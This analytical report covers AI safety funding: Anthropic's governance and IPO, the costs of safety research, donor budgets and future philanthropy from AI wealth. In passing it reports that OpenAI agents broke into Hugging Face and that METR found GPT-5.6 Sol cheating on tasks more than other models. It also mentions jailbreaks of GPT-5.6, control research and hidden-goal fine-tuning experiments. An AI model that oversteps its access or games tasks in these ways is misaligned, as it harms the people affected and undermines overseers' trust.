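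Amodei has also argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that Anthropic's commercial success follows from building safe AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). The argument is plausible for safety work that prevents harm to the customer, such as a model deleting the wrong files, but less plausible for work that prevents harm to other people. A company that uses Claude to write software gains little directly from work that stops someone else using Claude to build a weapon, and may not pay extra for it.

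### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its founders have gone further than OpenAI's to keep control from investors, using two special shares.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, holds a share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board, which supervises the people running the company. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the trust should have five independent trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The trustees do not run the company from day to day.

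Founder LLC, a company whose members are Anthropic's seven founders, holds the other special share. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of some directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that this percentage will not fall if Anthropic sells more shares and does not depend on how much of the company the founders own.

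The founders' holdings are fairly small. According to Financial Express, each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares after the November share sale. Together these shares were worth about $139 billion at the offer price, or 9% of the company. They also give each founder about 1.6% of the votes, which brings the founders' combined voting power to roughly 61%. Amazon and Google own more of Anthropic than the founders do, but strategic partners hold a class of shares with minimal voting rights. The philanthropic investor Omidyar Network, which bought a stake in 2024 to hold Anthropic to its ethical commitments, can also only try to persuade the company.

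Investors accepted these terms because they badly wanted the shares. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer. A developer that needs money when investors are less keen may have to give them more rights, as OpenAI did when it gave Microsoft a large claim on its profits. Existing shareholders cannot vote away the founders' control, but new investors could refuse to put in more money unless the founders gave up some of that control.

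OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues, while Anthropic's directors may balance those interests against the company's mission because it is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's arrangement protects the mission mainly through who makes the decisions, so it works only as long as the founders and trustees remain committed to the mission. It also doesn't protect the company from its bills, because a supplier with a long contract can demand payment without having voting rights.

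### Whether Anthropic speeds up the race

The main criticism of Anthropic's strategy is that it has added another strong competitor to a race that its founders consider dangerous. Each developer can point to the others as a reason to hurry, as OpenAI's lawyers did at the Musk trial when they said OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Another developer also makes it harder to agree to slow down, and Tuna told Forbes India that managing the risks of AI requires coordination across companies and countries. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that several advocacy groups have gone to court, alleging that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm.

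The chip shortage weakens this criticism in the short run, because most of the chips Anthropic buys would otherwise have gone to another developer. Over several years, however, its orders encourage suppliers to make more chips. Its models also set a standard for rivals to match, and rivals can learn from the methods that worked.

Anthropic replies that powerful AI is coming anyway and that the company can improve how the industry builds it. According to Moran, Amodei said on the day of the listing that the goal was a better industry, whether or not Anthropic was ahead of its rivals. In September he had urged developers everywhere to slow down, writing that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic still released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, later that month.

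Anthropic can release a model while asking everyone to slow down without being hypocritical. If it slowed down alone, it could lose its place at the frontier and with it, by its own argument, much of its ability to study the newest models and influence others. But Anthropic could also use this reasoning to excuse keeping pace with its rivals whatever they do.

Amodei's message marking the listing went further, because its promise did not depend on what rivals do. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. He added that it would not bend to business or political pressure, and that the money it had raised strengthened its resolve. Cash does make a delay easier to afford, but AI developers have revised safety pledges before. This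 one will be hardest to keep if a rival has already released a better model and Anthropic needs new revenue to pay for the compute it has ordered.

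## What safety research costs and what donated money can buy

Anthropic's founders argued that safety researchers need frontier models to study, and training those models costs billions of dollars. Some safety research does need a developer's resources, but much of the rest needs only salaries and a few rented chips, which donors can pay for. Other work requires permission to examine someone else's model, which a donation cannot buy.

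### What different kinds of research use

| What the work mainly uses | Example | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | Policy research on how middle powers can make AI safer | About $10 million for a whole round of grants |
| Salaries and some compute | Epoch AI's data on AI and tests of models | $68 million over three years |
| Access to a developer's models or records | Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents | More than $70 million over two years, for all its work |
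| Training at frontier scale | A final run the size of Grok 4's | About $0.7 billion in rent |

The policy example is Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), which invites proposals on what countries other than the United States and China can do. This might include hosting independent evaluators or helping to verify an international agreement. Most of the grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million, and they will mainly pay people to study, write and talk to officials.

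Theorists also need little besides salaries. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports an initial grant of $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, start an institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. The institute hopes to hire 10 to 30 of them by January and have 30 to 100 by September 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. If each cost $300,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would support 20 mathematicians for 20 months or 100 for four months.

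Researchers often evaluate models that anyone can download or buy access to. Epoch AI is using a $68 million renewal grant, worth more than twice what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years, to roughly triple its capacity. Useful work can also cost very little. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes a $2,500 grant in 2023 to Neuronpedia, a website where researchers explore the inner workings of models.

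Redwood's work shows that some safety research needs more than money. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate, including Redwood, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Stan reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, while Coefficient Giving says its staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years. The smaller figure may be about one year of the larger one. Neither sum could have bought the access the investigation needed, because only OpenAI could grant it.

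Training at frontier scale is also out of donors' reach, in this case because of its cost. Testing whether a new safety method still works when used throughout a frontier model's training would take a run costing about $0.7 billion at Grok 4's size, and a second run without the method, for comparison, would cost as much again. A developer can do the same experiment for far less by trying the method in a run it was going to pay for anyway.

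### The cost of one fine-tuning experiment

A large amount of research falls between free access and frontier training in cost and involves fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further to change its behaviour. For example, a researcher might fine-tune an open-weight model to pursue a hidden goal and then check which tests detect that goal.

Suppose the model has 50 billion active parameters and the researcher trains it on one billion tokens, or roughly 750 million words. Active parameters are those that the model uses for any one token, since many large models leave most of their parameters idle at each step. Processing a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore

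6 × (50 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

A single chip would take about 208 hours (750,000 seconds) at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the speed assumed for Grok 4. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $420.

The researcher will probably pay about ten times as much, or $4,000. The chips have to hold all of the model's parameters, including the idle ones, so the researcher must rent many chips at once. A small team rarely keeps them as busy as a large developer does. The researcher also pays for the chips while fixing mistakes, repeating failed runs and testing the finished model.

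Training Grok 4 took about 1.7 million times as many FLOP as this experiment needs. If the experiment costs $4,000, the rent for Grok 4's final run is about 175,000 times that. Many university groups can afford an experiment of this size.

Few of these researchers can afford a long series of experiments. Ten a month, at $4,000 each, would cost $480,000 a year, which is probably more than the researcher's salary. Coefficient Giving now encourages the organisations it funds to ask for larger compute budgets and higher salaries.

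Running a model as large as Kimi K3 costs about $1.1 million a year, which is harder still for an academic to afford. An academic could share the machines or rent them for a few weeks, but could not easily run a long research programme on them.

Academics call this difference in resources the compute gap. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) argues that researchers without industrial-scale compute can study smaller models and more efficient methods but may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems. The article reviews earlier work and does not measure the gap. How much the gap matters depends on the question. An academic can check a claim about fine-tuning for a few thousand dollars if the developer describes its method and the effect also appears in open-weight models, but only a few companies can check a claim about what happens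 when a developer trains a model with ten times as much compute.

### The $160 million grant to Resolution

Coefficient Giving's largest grant for AI safety so far is $160 million to Resolution, a charity that Geoffrey Irving leads. Resolution started in June 2026 and announced the grant in July. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) points out that the sum is about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it was a charity.

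The grant is small compared with a frontier developer's spending. By the estimate from Anthropic's prospectus, the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $33 million a day. At that rate, the full $160 million grant would last about five days, and the $108 million that is certain would last a little over three. Anthropic has since increased its spending. If the same share of its compute went to these uses in the third quarter, the full grant would have lasted just over two days.

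In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the charity Resolution plans to spend the money on researchers in several related areas, tokens for AI systems to help develop theory, and chips for small and medium-sized experiments. Unlike Anthropic, it rules out large training runs. Resolution will receive $52 million of the grant only if it hires successfully and turns out to need the compute. A small part of the other $108 million will go to other researchers and to services that the whole field shares.

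The comparison with Anthropic is therefore a poor guide to how much good the grant will do. Anthropic uses most of its compute to make and improve products, and Resolution doesn't need to match that. Anthropic's budget for safety research would be a fairer comparison, but the published accounts do not separate it from other research. Research results are also easy to share. If Resolution proved that a common way of supervising AI systems fails under certain conditions, every developer could use the proof, even if it cost less than Anthropic spends on compute in a week.

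The comparison shows which experiments Resolution will have to leave to others and how easily a developer could outbid the charity for chips or staff.

Resolution's plans also narrow the cost gap between theory and more expensive work. A theorist used to need only a salary and an office. Resolution believes frontier models can now make useful theoretical progress, so its theorists will also need a budget for tokens. If the best models for this are closed, part of the donation will go to the developers that sell access to them, at prices those developers set.

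### How much donors give in a year

The best recent estimate of total giving to AI safety comes from the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), which lists 11 funders and how much each gives. The bottom row of the table shows the sum of those amounts.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
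| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | About $20 million | About $60 million |
| Total | About $550 million | About $1.8 billion |

The 2025 figures come mainly from funders' grant lists and public statements. The 2026 figures involve more guesswork. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, showed a running total of $89 million on its website at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026. The bulletin doubles the difference to estimate a full year, so one unusually large grant in the spring could have made the estimate much too high. Its estimate for the OpenAI Foundation starts from $130 million in grants already made and a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes.

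Some money is counted twice because one funder sometimes gives to another, but the bulletin says this should not change the overall picture much. How broadly AI safety is defined matters more. The OpenAI Foundation's programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, and the total for 2026 falls to about $1.5 billion if the programme is left out. Coefficient Giving puts its own commitments for 2025 at $351 million, compared with the bulletin's $400 million, perhaps because it counts a narrower range of work.

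Funders also commit money before recipients spend it. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. But its grants to Redwood and Epoch AI cover two and three years respectively, so the recipients will spend much of this year's money after 2026. Charitable spending on AI safety in 2026 is probably well below $1.8 billion.

Even so, giving has grown very quickly. Coefficient Giving committed only $168 million in 2024. It argued in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) that donors were giving about 20 times as much to limit climate change, or $9 billion to $15 billion a year. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024. The lower end is close to the bulletin's total for a year later, so the two estimates must define the field differently. The 20-fold gap is therefore only a rough guide, and it has narrowed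 since then. The $1.8 billion would still pay for only two or three final training runs of Grok 4's size.

A few funders supply most of this money, but they make many small grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts all 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported in 2025 by subject, based on their websites. About 86% of the $34 million went to work on AI. The average grant across all subjects was about $380,000, enough to pay for one or two researchers and some compute for a year.

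### Borrowing models and compute

Researchers can do more than their budgets allow if someone lends them access to a model or time on chips. The lender can usually withdraw this help, so researchers may hesitate to publish something the lender will dislike.

Developers sometimes let outsiders test a model before its release. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 "within hours". A universal jailbreak is a way of wording almost any request so that it gets past a model's safeguards, in this case those against helping hackers. OpenAI says it fixed the problem before the public release. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated on tasks more than any other public model METR had assessed.

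The developer can end this kind of access at any time, unless a law or contract prevents it. Evaluators that depend on a developer for access can still publish results unfavorable to it, as METR did with OpenAI. But the developer may also decide how much an evaluator can publish about confidential work, and 80,000 Hours (2026), a career advice charity, describes METR's November report on Anthropic as redacted. A government is in a stronger position than a charity. When the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed the model, OpenAI did so.

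Anyone can pay to test a model that is on sale, but the seller sets the terms. Marciniak notes that a company's terms of service can define what research it permits and when it may suspend an account. Open-weight models give researchers more freedom because the developer cannot take back a downloaded copy, but these models are usually some months behind the frontier.

Some donors give computing resources. Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits on Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models, for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The full amount would cover about a dozen experiments at $4,000 each. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori donate computing capacity to scientists and universities, according to Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026).

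A company can influence research by declining to renew its credits or by choosing which topics to support. Thinking Machines releases open-weight models, and it suggests studying how to make such models safer to release. This is a good topic, and the company also suggests research on measuring risk. But a researcher who concluded that nobody should release such models would be relying on credits from a company that releases them. Marciniak adds that academics who depend on one provider's platform may drift towards topics that suit it, and that other researchers may find their results harder to reproduce.

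Fellowships give newcomers a mentor and often an introduction to the field. Coefficient Giving funds one of the largest, ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS). MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them at AI companies. Those hires spread knowledge between the companies and outside researchers, but a fellow who hopes for a job at an AI company has a reason to avoid annoying it. Donors who want independent researchers therefore need to fund both fellowships and jobs for fellows afterwards.

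Governments can provide computers for public use. The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in 2024, partly with computing that companies contributed. Charities offer smaller versions, such as Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, which provides grants, office space and compute in San Francisco and Berlin. Researchers who use public or charitable computers can criticise a developer without risking the compute for their next experiment, unless that developer donated the chips. Their access still depends on the budget of a government or charity that may have other priorities next year.

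The UK's Alignment Project, run by the AI Security Institute, combines several of these arrangements. It offers both money and dedicated compute (UK government, *The Alignment Project*). It began in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million, and the subjects include cryptography, game theory and cognitive science (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*).

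OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million, or about 21%, and UK AISI also names Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the funders. OpenAI says its money does not affect which projects the institute chooses. A pooled fund makes this easier to believe, because researchers receive their grants from the institute rather than OpenAI. The institute would keep about four fifths of the money if OpenAI left, but it would lose more if all the AI companies left together, so it still has some reason to keep them content.

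Developers can also let outside evaluators work within the company, where they may see unreleased models, internal tests and the staff's plans. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could learn more than any other outsiders, but they would also depend most on the goodwill of the company, which could restrict what they see or publish, or ask them to leave. Astral Codex Ten reports that some employees of frontier developers are organising to hold their chief executives to the promises they made that month, which would make it more awkward for a company to back out quietly.

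Donors can help keep these arrangements independent by paying the evaluators, so that the company being examined does not have to. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #189* that the Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a related prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping developers inspect one another.

Groups that are independent of developers may still depend on a single donor. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the bulletin's expected total for 2026, and it is Resolution's only funder so far. Coefficient Giving said in its 2025 article that many of its best grantees wanted no single source to supply most of their money. Policy groups especially need varied funders. A conservative group may lose influence if it relies on donors whom conservatives distrust, and a European group may look less credible if most of its money is American. Coefficient Giving claimed that, for these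 reasons, the grants it recommended to other donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as its main funder's next best grant. It made this claim while appealing for donors, before the rapid growth of 2026.

### Competing for researchers

An organisation with money and access still needs people who can do the work. Coefficient Giving says in *Project Tailwind*, its call for founders of new safety organisations, that "top talent is the bottleneck to progress", and it offers a reward to anyone who refers a successful founder. Astral Codex Ten reports that Coefficient Giving will pay up to $2 million to develop an idea, up to $20 million to build an organisation, and sometimes more.

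Developers compete with charities for many of the same people, and most can offer shares that may multiply in value, which charities can't. Resolution promises to pay well above what charities and universities normally offer, but says it won't match the equity at frontier developers. A researcher who joins it instead of a frontier developer gives up money for the chance to choose different problems or publish more freely.

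Higher pay helps a charity hire but reduces how many people each donation supports. A charity with $10 million a year for staff can employ 25 researchers if each costs $400,000, but only 16 if competition raises the cost to $600,000. When several charities receive more money at once and pursue the same experienced researchers, part of the money just raises pay, much as extra spending on chips raises their price when factories are full. Universities may lose out most, because they often cannot pay one person far more than their colleagues.

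Hiring a safety researcher away from a developer also adds less than hiring someone new to the field, because the researcher might have done similar work in the old job, with better access to models. The gain comes from greater independence, or from work the developer would not have supported.

Money can increase the supply of researchers over time. Tsimerman's institute recruits mathematicians who had not worked on AI safety, and MATS trains people at the start of their careers. These programmes take months or years to produce experienced researchers, so a donor who wants more research next year may have to fund higher salaries, while one willing to wait can fund training instead.

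### Whether serious safety work happens only inside developers

OpenAI argues in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute. Some people go further and say that serious safety work can now only be done at these developers. They argue that outsiders study old models while the important problems arise in new ones, and that a donor's money would achieve little compared with what developers would spend anyway.

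The argument is strong for research on training, because a developer's staff can try ideas every week that an outsider could not afford to try once. Resolution partly agrees, describing developers as having more resources and learning faster from their experiments. It hopes to match their pace in theory and small experiments, which an outsider can afford.

The argument is much weaker for evaluation. The AI Security Institute found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 that OpenAI then had to fix. Outsiders also build tools that developers use. Donors supported Cybench, a set of computer security tests from Stanford, and LAB-Bench, which tests models' abilities in biology. Both now help assess frontier models before release. Redwood developed methods for keeping an AI system under control even if it tries to get around the rules, and Coefficient Giving reports that the AI Security Institute now works on the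 same approach.

Developers can also fire their own staff or restrict what they say publicly, a constraint that outsiders do not share. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety employees. According to 80,000 Hours, they had been working on the problem of models becoming harder to monitor, and some developers have since added contract clauses that limit what staff may say publicly. The firings may have had reasons unrelated to safety, but they show that a developer can end a safety researcher's work as easily as an evaluator's access.

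The opposing view is that cheap, independent work gets too little money because large funders overlook it. *Regranting in 2026* describes a donor who paid for five weeks of a researcher's time so that he could study AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. A year later the researcher founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of Claude Opus 4 at Anthropic's request. But supporters of small grants naturally choose their best cases, so this example does not show how often such grants produce results.

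Zvi Mowshowitz has helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times. He writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find good applications in 2021, but that in 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support. He thinks donors with local knowledge should look for projects that others would struggle to assess, because somebody is probably already funding the obvious ones. He also favours mathematical theory and other research outside the main approaches.

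Growth in 2026 has probably filled many of the gaps he saw, but unevenly. Astral Codex Ten wrote in September that billionaires had most of the obvious causes covered, and that small donors mattered most to political groups and candidates who cannot accept certain institutional money. Coefficient Giving has shortened its vetting and approved Tsimerman's grant in 12 days, but says staff time still limits how much it can do. A funder short of staff time can handle one grant of $20 million more easily than 200 grants of $100,000. *We're building grantmaking.ai* makes a similar point about projects that need as little as $30,000 to survive another quarter, though it comes from a team building a service to fill that gap.

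The funding shortage is clearest in China. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent safety work there has almost no money, although the country has 539 billionaires. Chinese law requires charities to accept Communist Party leadership, which makes it hard to fund independent organisations even when donors are willing. Outside donors may therefore have few ways to help, even though the field is badly neglected.

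For a donor choosing between projects, the resources a project lacks therefore matter more than whether the work is inside or outside a developer. A grant can quickly pay for a theorist's salary, a set of tests or a hundred fine-tuning experiments. It can't make a developer open its records, and even a very large grant would pay for little frontier training. Developers have the least reason to fund research that might show a product should not be released, so donated money is hardest to replace there.

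## How wealth from AI companies returns as donations to safety research

Donors may soon have far more money for safety research, and most of it would come from shares in the companies whose models the research examines. Anthropic's November listing gave its shares a public price, and many shareholders have promised to donate a large part of their holdings. How much of that money funds safety research depends on decisions that most of these donors have not yet made.

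### What the owners have promised

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the pledge at $112 billion, based on the offer price of $83 a share. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits a further 5% of the company's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval.

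Employees can pledge shares too, and Anthropic matches their donations. According to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays estimates by TechCrunch, the company gives three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee donates, and one for each that a newer employee donates. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that about half of Anthropic's employees take part. The OpenAI Foundation is the other large owner, with 26% of OpenAI.

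| Source | What it covers | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their shares | $112 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company | $71 billion |
| Anthropic's matching shares | 550 million shares held in reserve | $46 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | Pledged shares (TechCrunch's estimate) | $20 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | $130–222 billion |

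The Anthropic figures use the offer price, so they are somewhat lower than TechCrunch's, which assumed about $95 a share. The range for the OpenAI Foundation comes from two valuations of OpenAI, one older and one newer. The four Anthropic rows add up to about 17% of the company, close to the "roughly 20 percent" the company claims in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

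The Public Benefit Fund may do little for outside safety research. Anthropic says it keeps safety research in-house because the work has both commercial and public value. Its main example of what the fund might pay for is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Outside safety groups can hope for more money from the founders, the employees and the OpenAI Foundation.

Anthropic employees donated shares in August 2026, and in October the company matched them with about 28 million shares worth $2.0 billion, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. That match exceeds the $1.8 billion that the AI safety funder bulletin forecasts all donors will give to the field this year. But the employees chose charities of every kind, not just AI safety groups, and some of the shares may stay in charitable accounts for years.

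### From a share to a grant

Donors may not fulfill their pledges. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones did.

The founders also have to wait, because a lock-up agreement stops insiders from selling or transferring shares for a period after the listing. They can transfer up to 29% of their holdings from about mid-May 2027 and the rest by mid-November 2027, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Employees could sell 10% on the day of the listing and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must set the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days.

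Selling this much stock will be difficult. The founders have pledged about 1.3 billion shares, more than the 980 million in November's record-breaking offering. Other shareholders will be selling at the same time, since up to 1.6 billion shares become eligible for sale in the first 76 days. One market strategist compares Anthropic with the chip maker Cerebras, whose shares fell in September as insiders became free to sell.

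Many employees will use a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. The donor gives up ownership of the shares and takes the tax deduction immediately, but can recommend grants from the account years later. US law makes most private foundations distribute about 5% of their assets a year, but sets no minimum for donor-advised funds or for a company like the one that will hold the Public Benefit Fund. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund provider Daffy, expects AI employees to give quickly, though he has an interest in saying so. If the OpenAI Foundation gives away its planned $1 billion in one year, it will distribute less than 1% of the value of its stake that year.

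The donor then chooses a cause. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the employees' money will go to AI safety and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the donations that do the most good. The movement also favours global health and animal welfare, so its influence does not guarantee money for AI safety. At least one founder will donate to Trump Accounts, a US savings programme for children.

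The table shows how the value of the founders' pledged shares turns into yearly grants. The 29%, the 80% (already included in the first row) and the 5% payout come from the rules and promises above. The other percentages are illustrations.

| Step | Cautious case | Generous case |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged shares at the offer price | $112 billion | $112 billion |
| Transfers to charity by the end of 2028 | 29%, or $32 billion | 100%, or $112 billion |
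| Yearly payout | 5%, or $1.6 billion | 10%, or $11.2 billion |
| Portion for AI safety | 10%, or $0.16 billion | 50%, or $5.6 billion |

The results differ by a factor of about 35 even though both cases start from the same share price. A safety organisation can therefore learn very little about next year's budget from a headline about the value of the pledges.

### Forecasts of the total

Two widely quoted forecasts cover giving to all causes. Coefficient Giving chief executive Alexander Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan notes that Berger's projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, and only Anthropic has done so. Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that AI wealth had created about $370 billion of charitable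 assets, which could support $37 billion to $100 billion of spending a year.

The lower end of Ransohoff's range is 10% of the assets each year, twice the legal minimum for a foundation. If 5% of Berger's $40 billion a year went to AI safety, the field would get $2 billion a year, slightly more than donors are expected to commit to it in 2026.

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) estimates how much money would reach AI safety in a strict sense. The model starts with $310.7 billion of assets and reduces the total to account for how long owners need to sell, how quickly they give the money away and which causes they choose. In its central case, yearly funding for safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays almost flat until 2035. Anthropic's founders supply about $3.68 billion of the yearly total and the OpenAI Foundation $3.17 billion.

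These figures imply the founders would spend 4.7% of their pledged wealth on AI safety every year, and the OpenAI Foundation 1.4% of its stake. The founders' rate is possible for people who started a company because they worried about AI, but it is near the top of the range in the table above. The foundation would have to give safety about 13 times the $250 million the bulletin expects from it this year.

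Events since July have changed some of the inputs. The model values the founders' pledge at $78.3 billion, but with the $112 billion from the listing, the founders would supply about $5.3 billion a year. The lock-up also lets them start in 2027. PierreChuzeville calls the model a scenario rather than a forecast. Its most useful result may be that the field could use little of the money at first.

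### Whether the field can spend the money well

Absorptive capacity is how much new money a field can spend well in a given period. In PierreChuzeville's model, AI safety can absorb only $0.92 billion of the $6.84 billion available in 2028. Unspent money reaches about $20 billion by the end of 2032, and the field cannot absorb a full year's funding until 2033.

Donors may already be close to that limit. The model starts from $0.22 billion of funding in 2025, whereas the bulletin's figure for that year is about $0.55 billion because it defines the field more broadly. Multiplying the $0.92 billion by the ratio of those two figures, 2.5, gives about $2.3 billion, and the bulletin's forecast for donor commitments in 2026, two years earlier, is $1.8 billion. Because of multi-year grants, it is partly true both that the field can grow faster than the model assumes and that donors are committing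 money faster than recipients can spend it well.

People are the main limit. If each researcher costs $400,000 a year, $0.92 billion pays for 2,300 of them and $6.84 billion for about 17,000. An organisation that doubles its staff every year also needs more managers, and it usually gets them by taking its best researchers away from research.

Someone also has to choose the grants, and Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, told KSL that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". At the Survival and Flourishing Fund's average of about $380,000, giving away $6.84 billion would take 18,000 grants a year. With grants as large as Resolution's $160 million, it would take 43. Funders in a hurry will tend to make large grants to organisations that other funders already support, because checking an unknown group takes time. The best-known groups could then receive more than they can use while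 unfamiliar ideas go unfunded.

One answer is to spend more on compute. If each of those 2,300 researchers ran ten fine-tuning experiments a month, at a cost of $480,000 a year for each researcher, the field could use another $1.1 billion a year without hiring anyone. Donors could even pay the roughly $1.4 billion it would cost to test a safety method at frontier scale. But the researchers would still need a team that could carry out the training runs, and most people with that experience work for developers.

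Another answer is to build capacity before the money comes. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, has spent months looking for anything that would stop it from growing. Recipients need mobile phones, so it found investors to build up a supply. The equivalent in AI safety is training grantmakers, research managers and new researchers. That takes longer than supplying phones, which is a reason to start before 2028.

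A delay does little harm if the money keeps its value and the problem still exists in 2033. It could do a lot of harm if developers build much more powerful AI before then, because later research cannot influence how they build it. Donors should therefore accept more failed grants in return for speed if they expect rapid progress, and can be more selective if they expect slow progress.

### When AI shares fall, or rise very fast

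Nearly all the expected money depends on the value of two companies. Investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 for an Anthropic share in March 2025 and $83 in November 2026, almost 15 times as much. Prices that rise so quickly can also fall quickly. A 60% fall would reduce the founders' $112 billion pledge to $45 billion. OpenAI's value would probably fall at the same time, so having two sources protects the field less than it seems to.

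The Public Benefit Fund can grow faster than Anthropic's value because the board may add another 2% of the company's shares each time that value rises 50% above a baseline. The baseline is the offer price, according to UA.News. At $83 a share, a 5% stake is worth about $71 billion. At $124.50, a 7% stake would be worth about $148 billion, so a 50% rise in the share price could more than double the fund.

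A safety group that hires 50 people based on such figures may have to lay them off after a crash. Effective altruists faced a similar loss in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with a fund financed by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. Charities lost grants they had been promised, and some faced demands to return money they had already received.

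Charities are less likely to have to return gifts from Anthropic's donors than gifts from FTX's. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, said in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that even if the whole industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations of shares that employees had earned legitimately. A collapse would still stop future gifts, but charities can protect themselves by selling donated shares immediately and keeping two years' costs in cash.

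The harm from a crash would depend on its cause. If AI shares fell because progress had stalled, safety research would be less urgent, so a smaller budget would do less harm. A crash would do more harm if it had a financial cause, such as high interest rates or the failure of a data-centre builder, and developers kept improving their models with the chips they already had. Safety groups would then lose their funding when their work was as urgent as before.

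Very fast progress brings the opposite problem. AI shares would probably rise sharply, so donors would have the most money when it was most needed. But developers would also have more money, and would bid up researchers' pay and the price of renting chips. The safety field could not train thousands of people in a year to use the extra donations. Money that a charity received two or three years earlier would do more good, because the charity would already have hired staff who had since gained experience.

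### Critics who depend on AI wealth

Stan describes independent scrutiny of frontier AI as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". The concern is conflicts of interest as well as falling budgets. Suppose a foundation holds $1 billion of Anthropic shares and gives an evaluator $5 million. If the evaluator publishes a finding that lowers the share price by 5%, the foundation loses $50 million, ten times its grant, and the evaluator's staff can see this without anyone threatening them.

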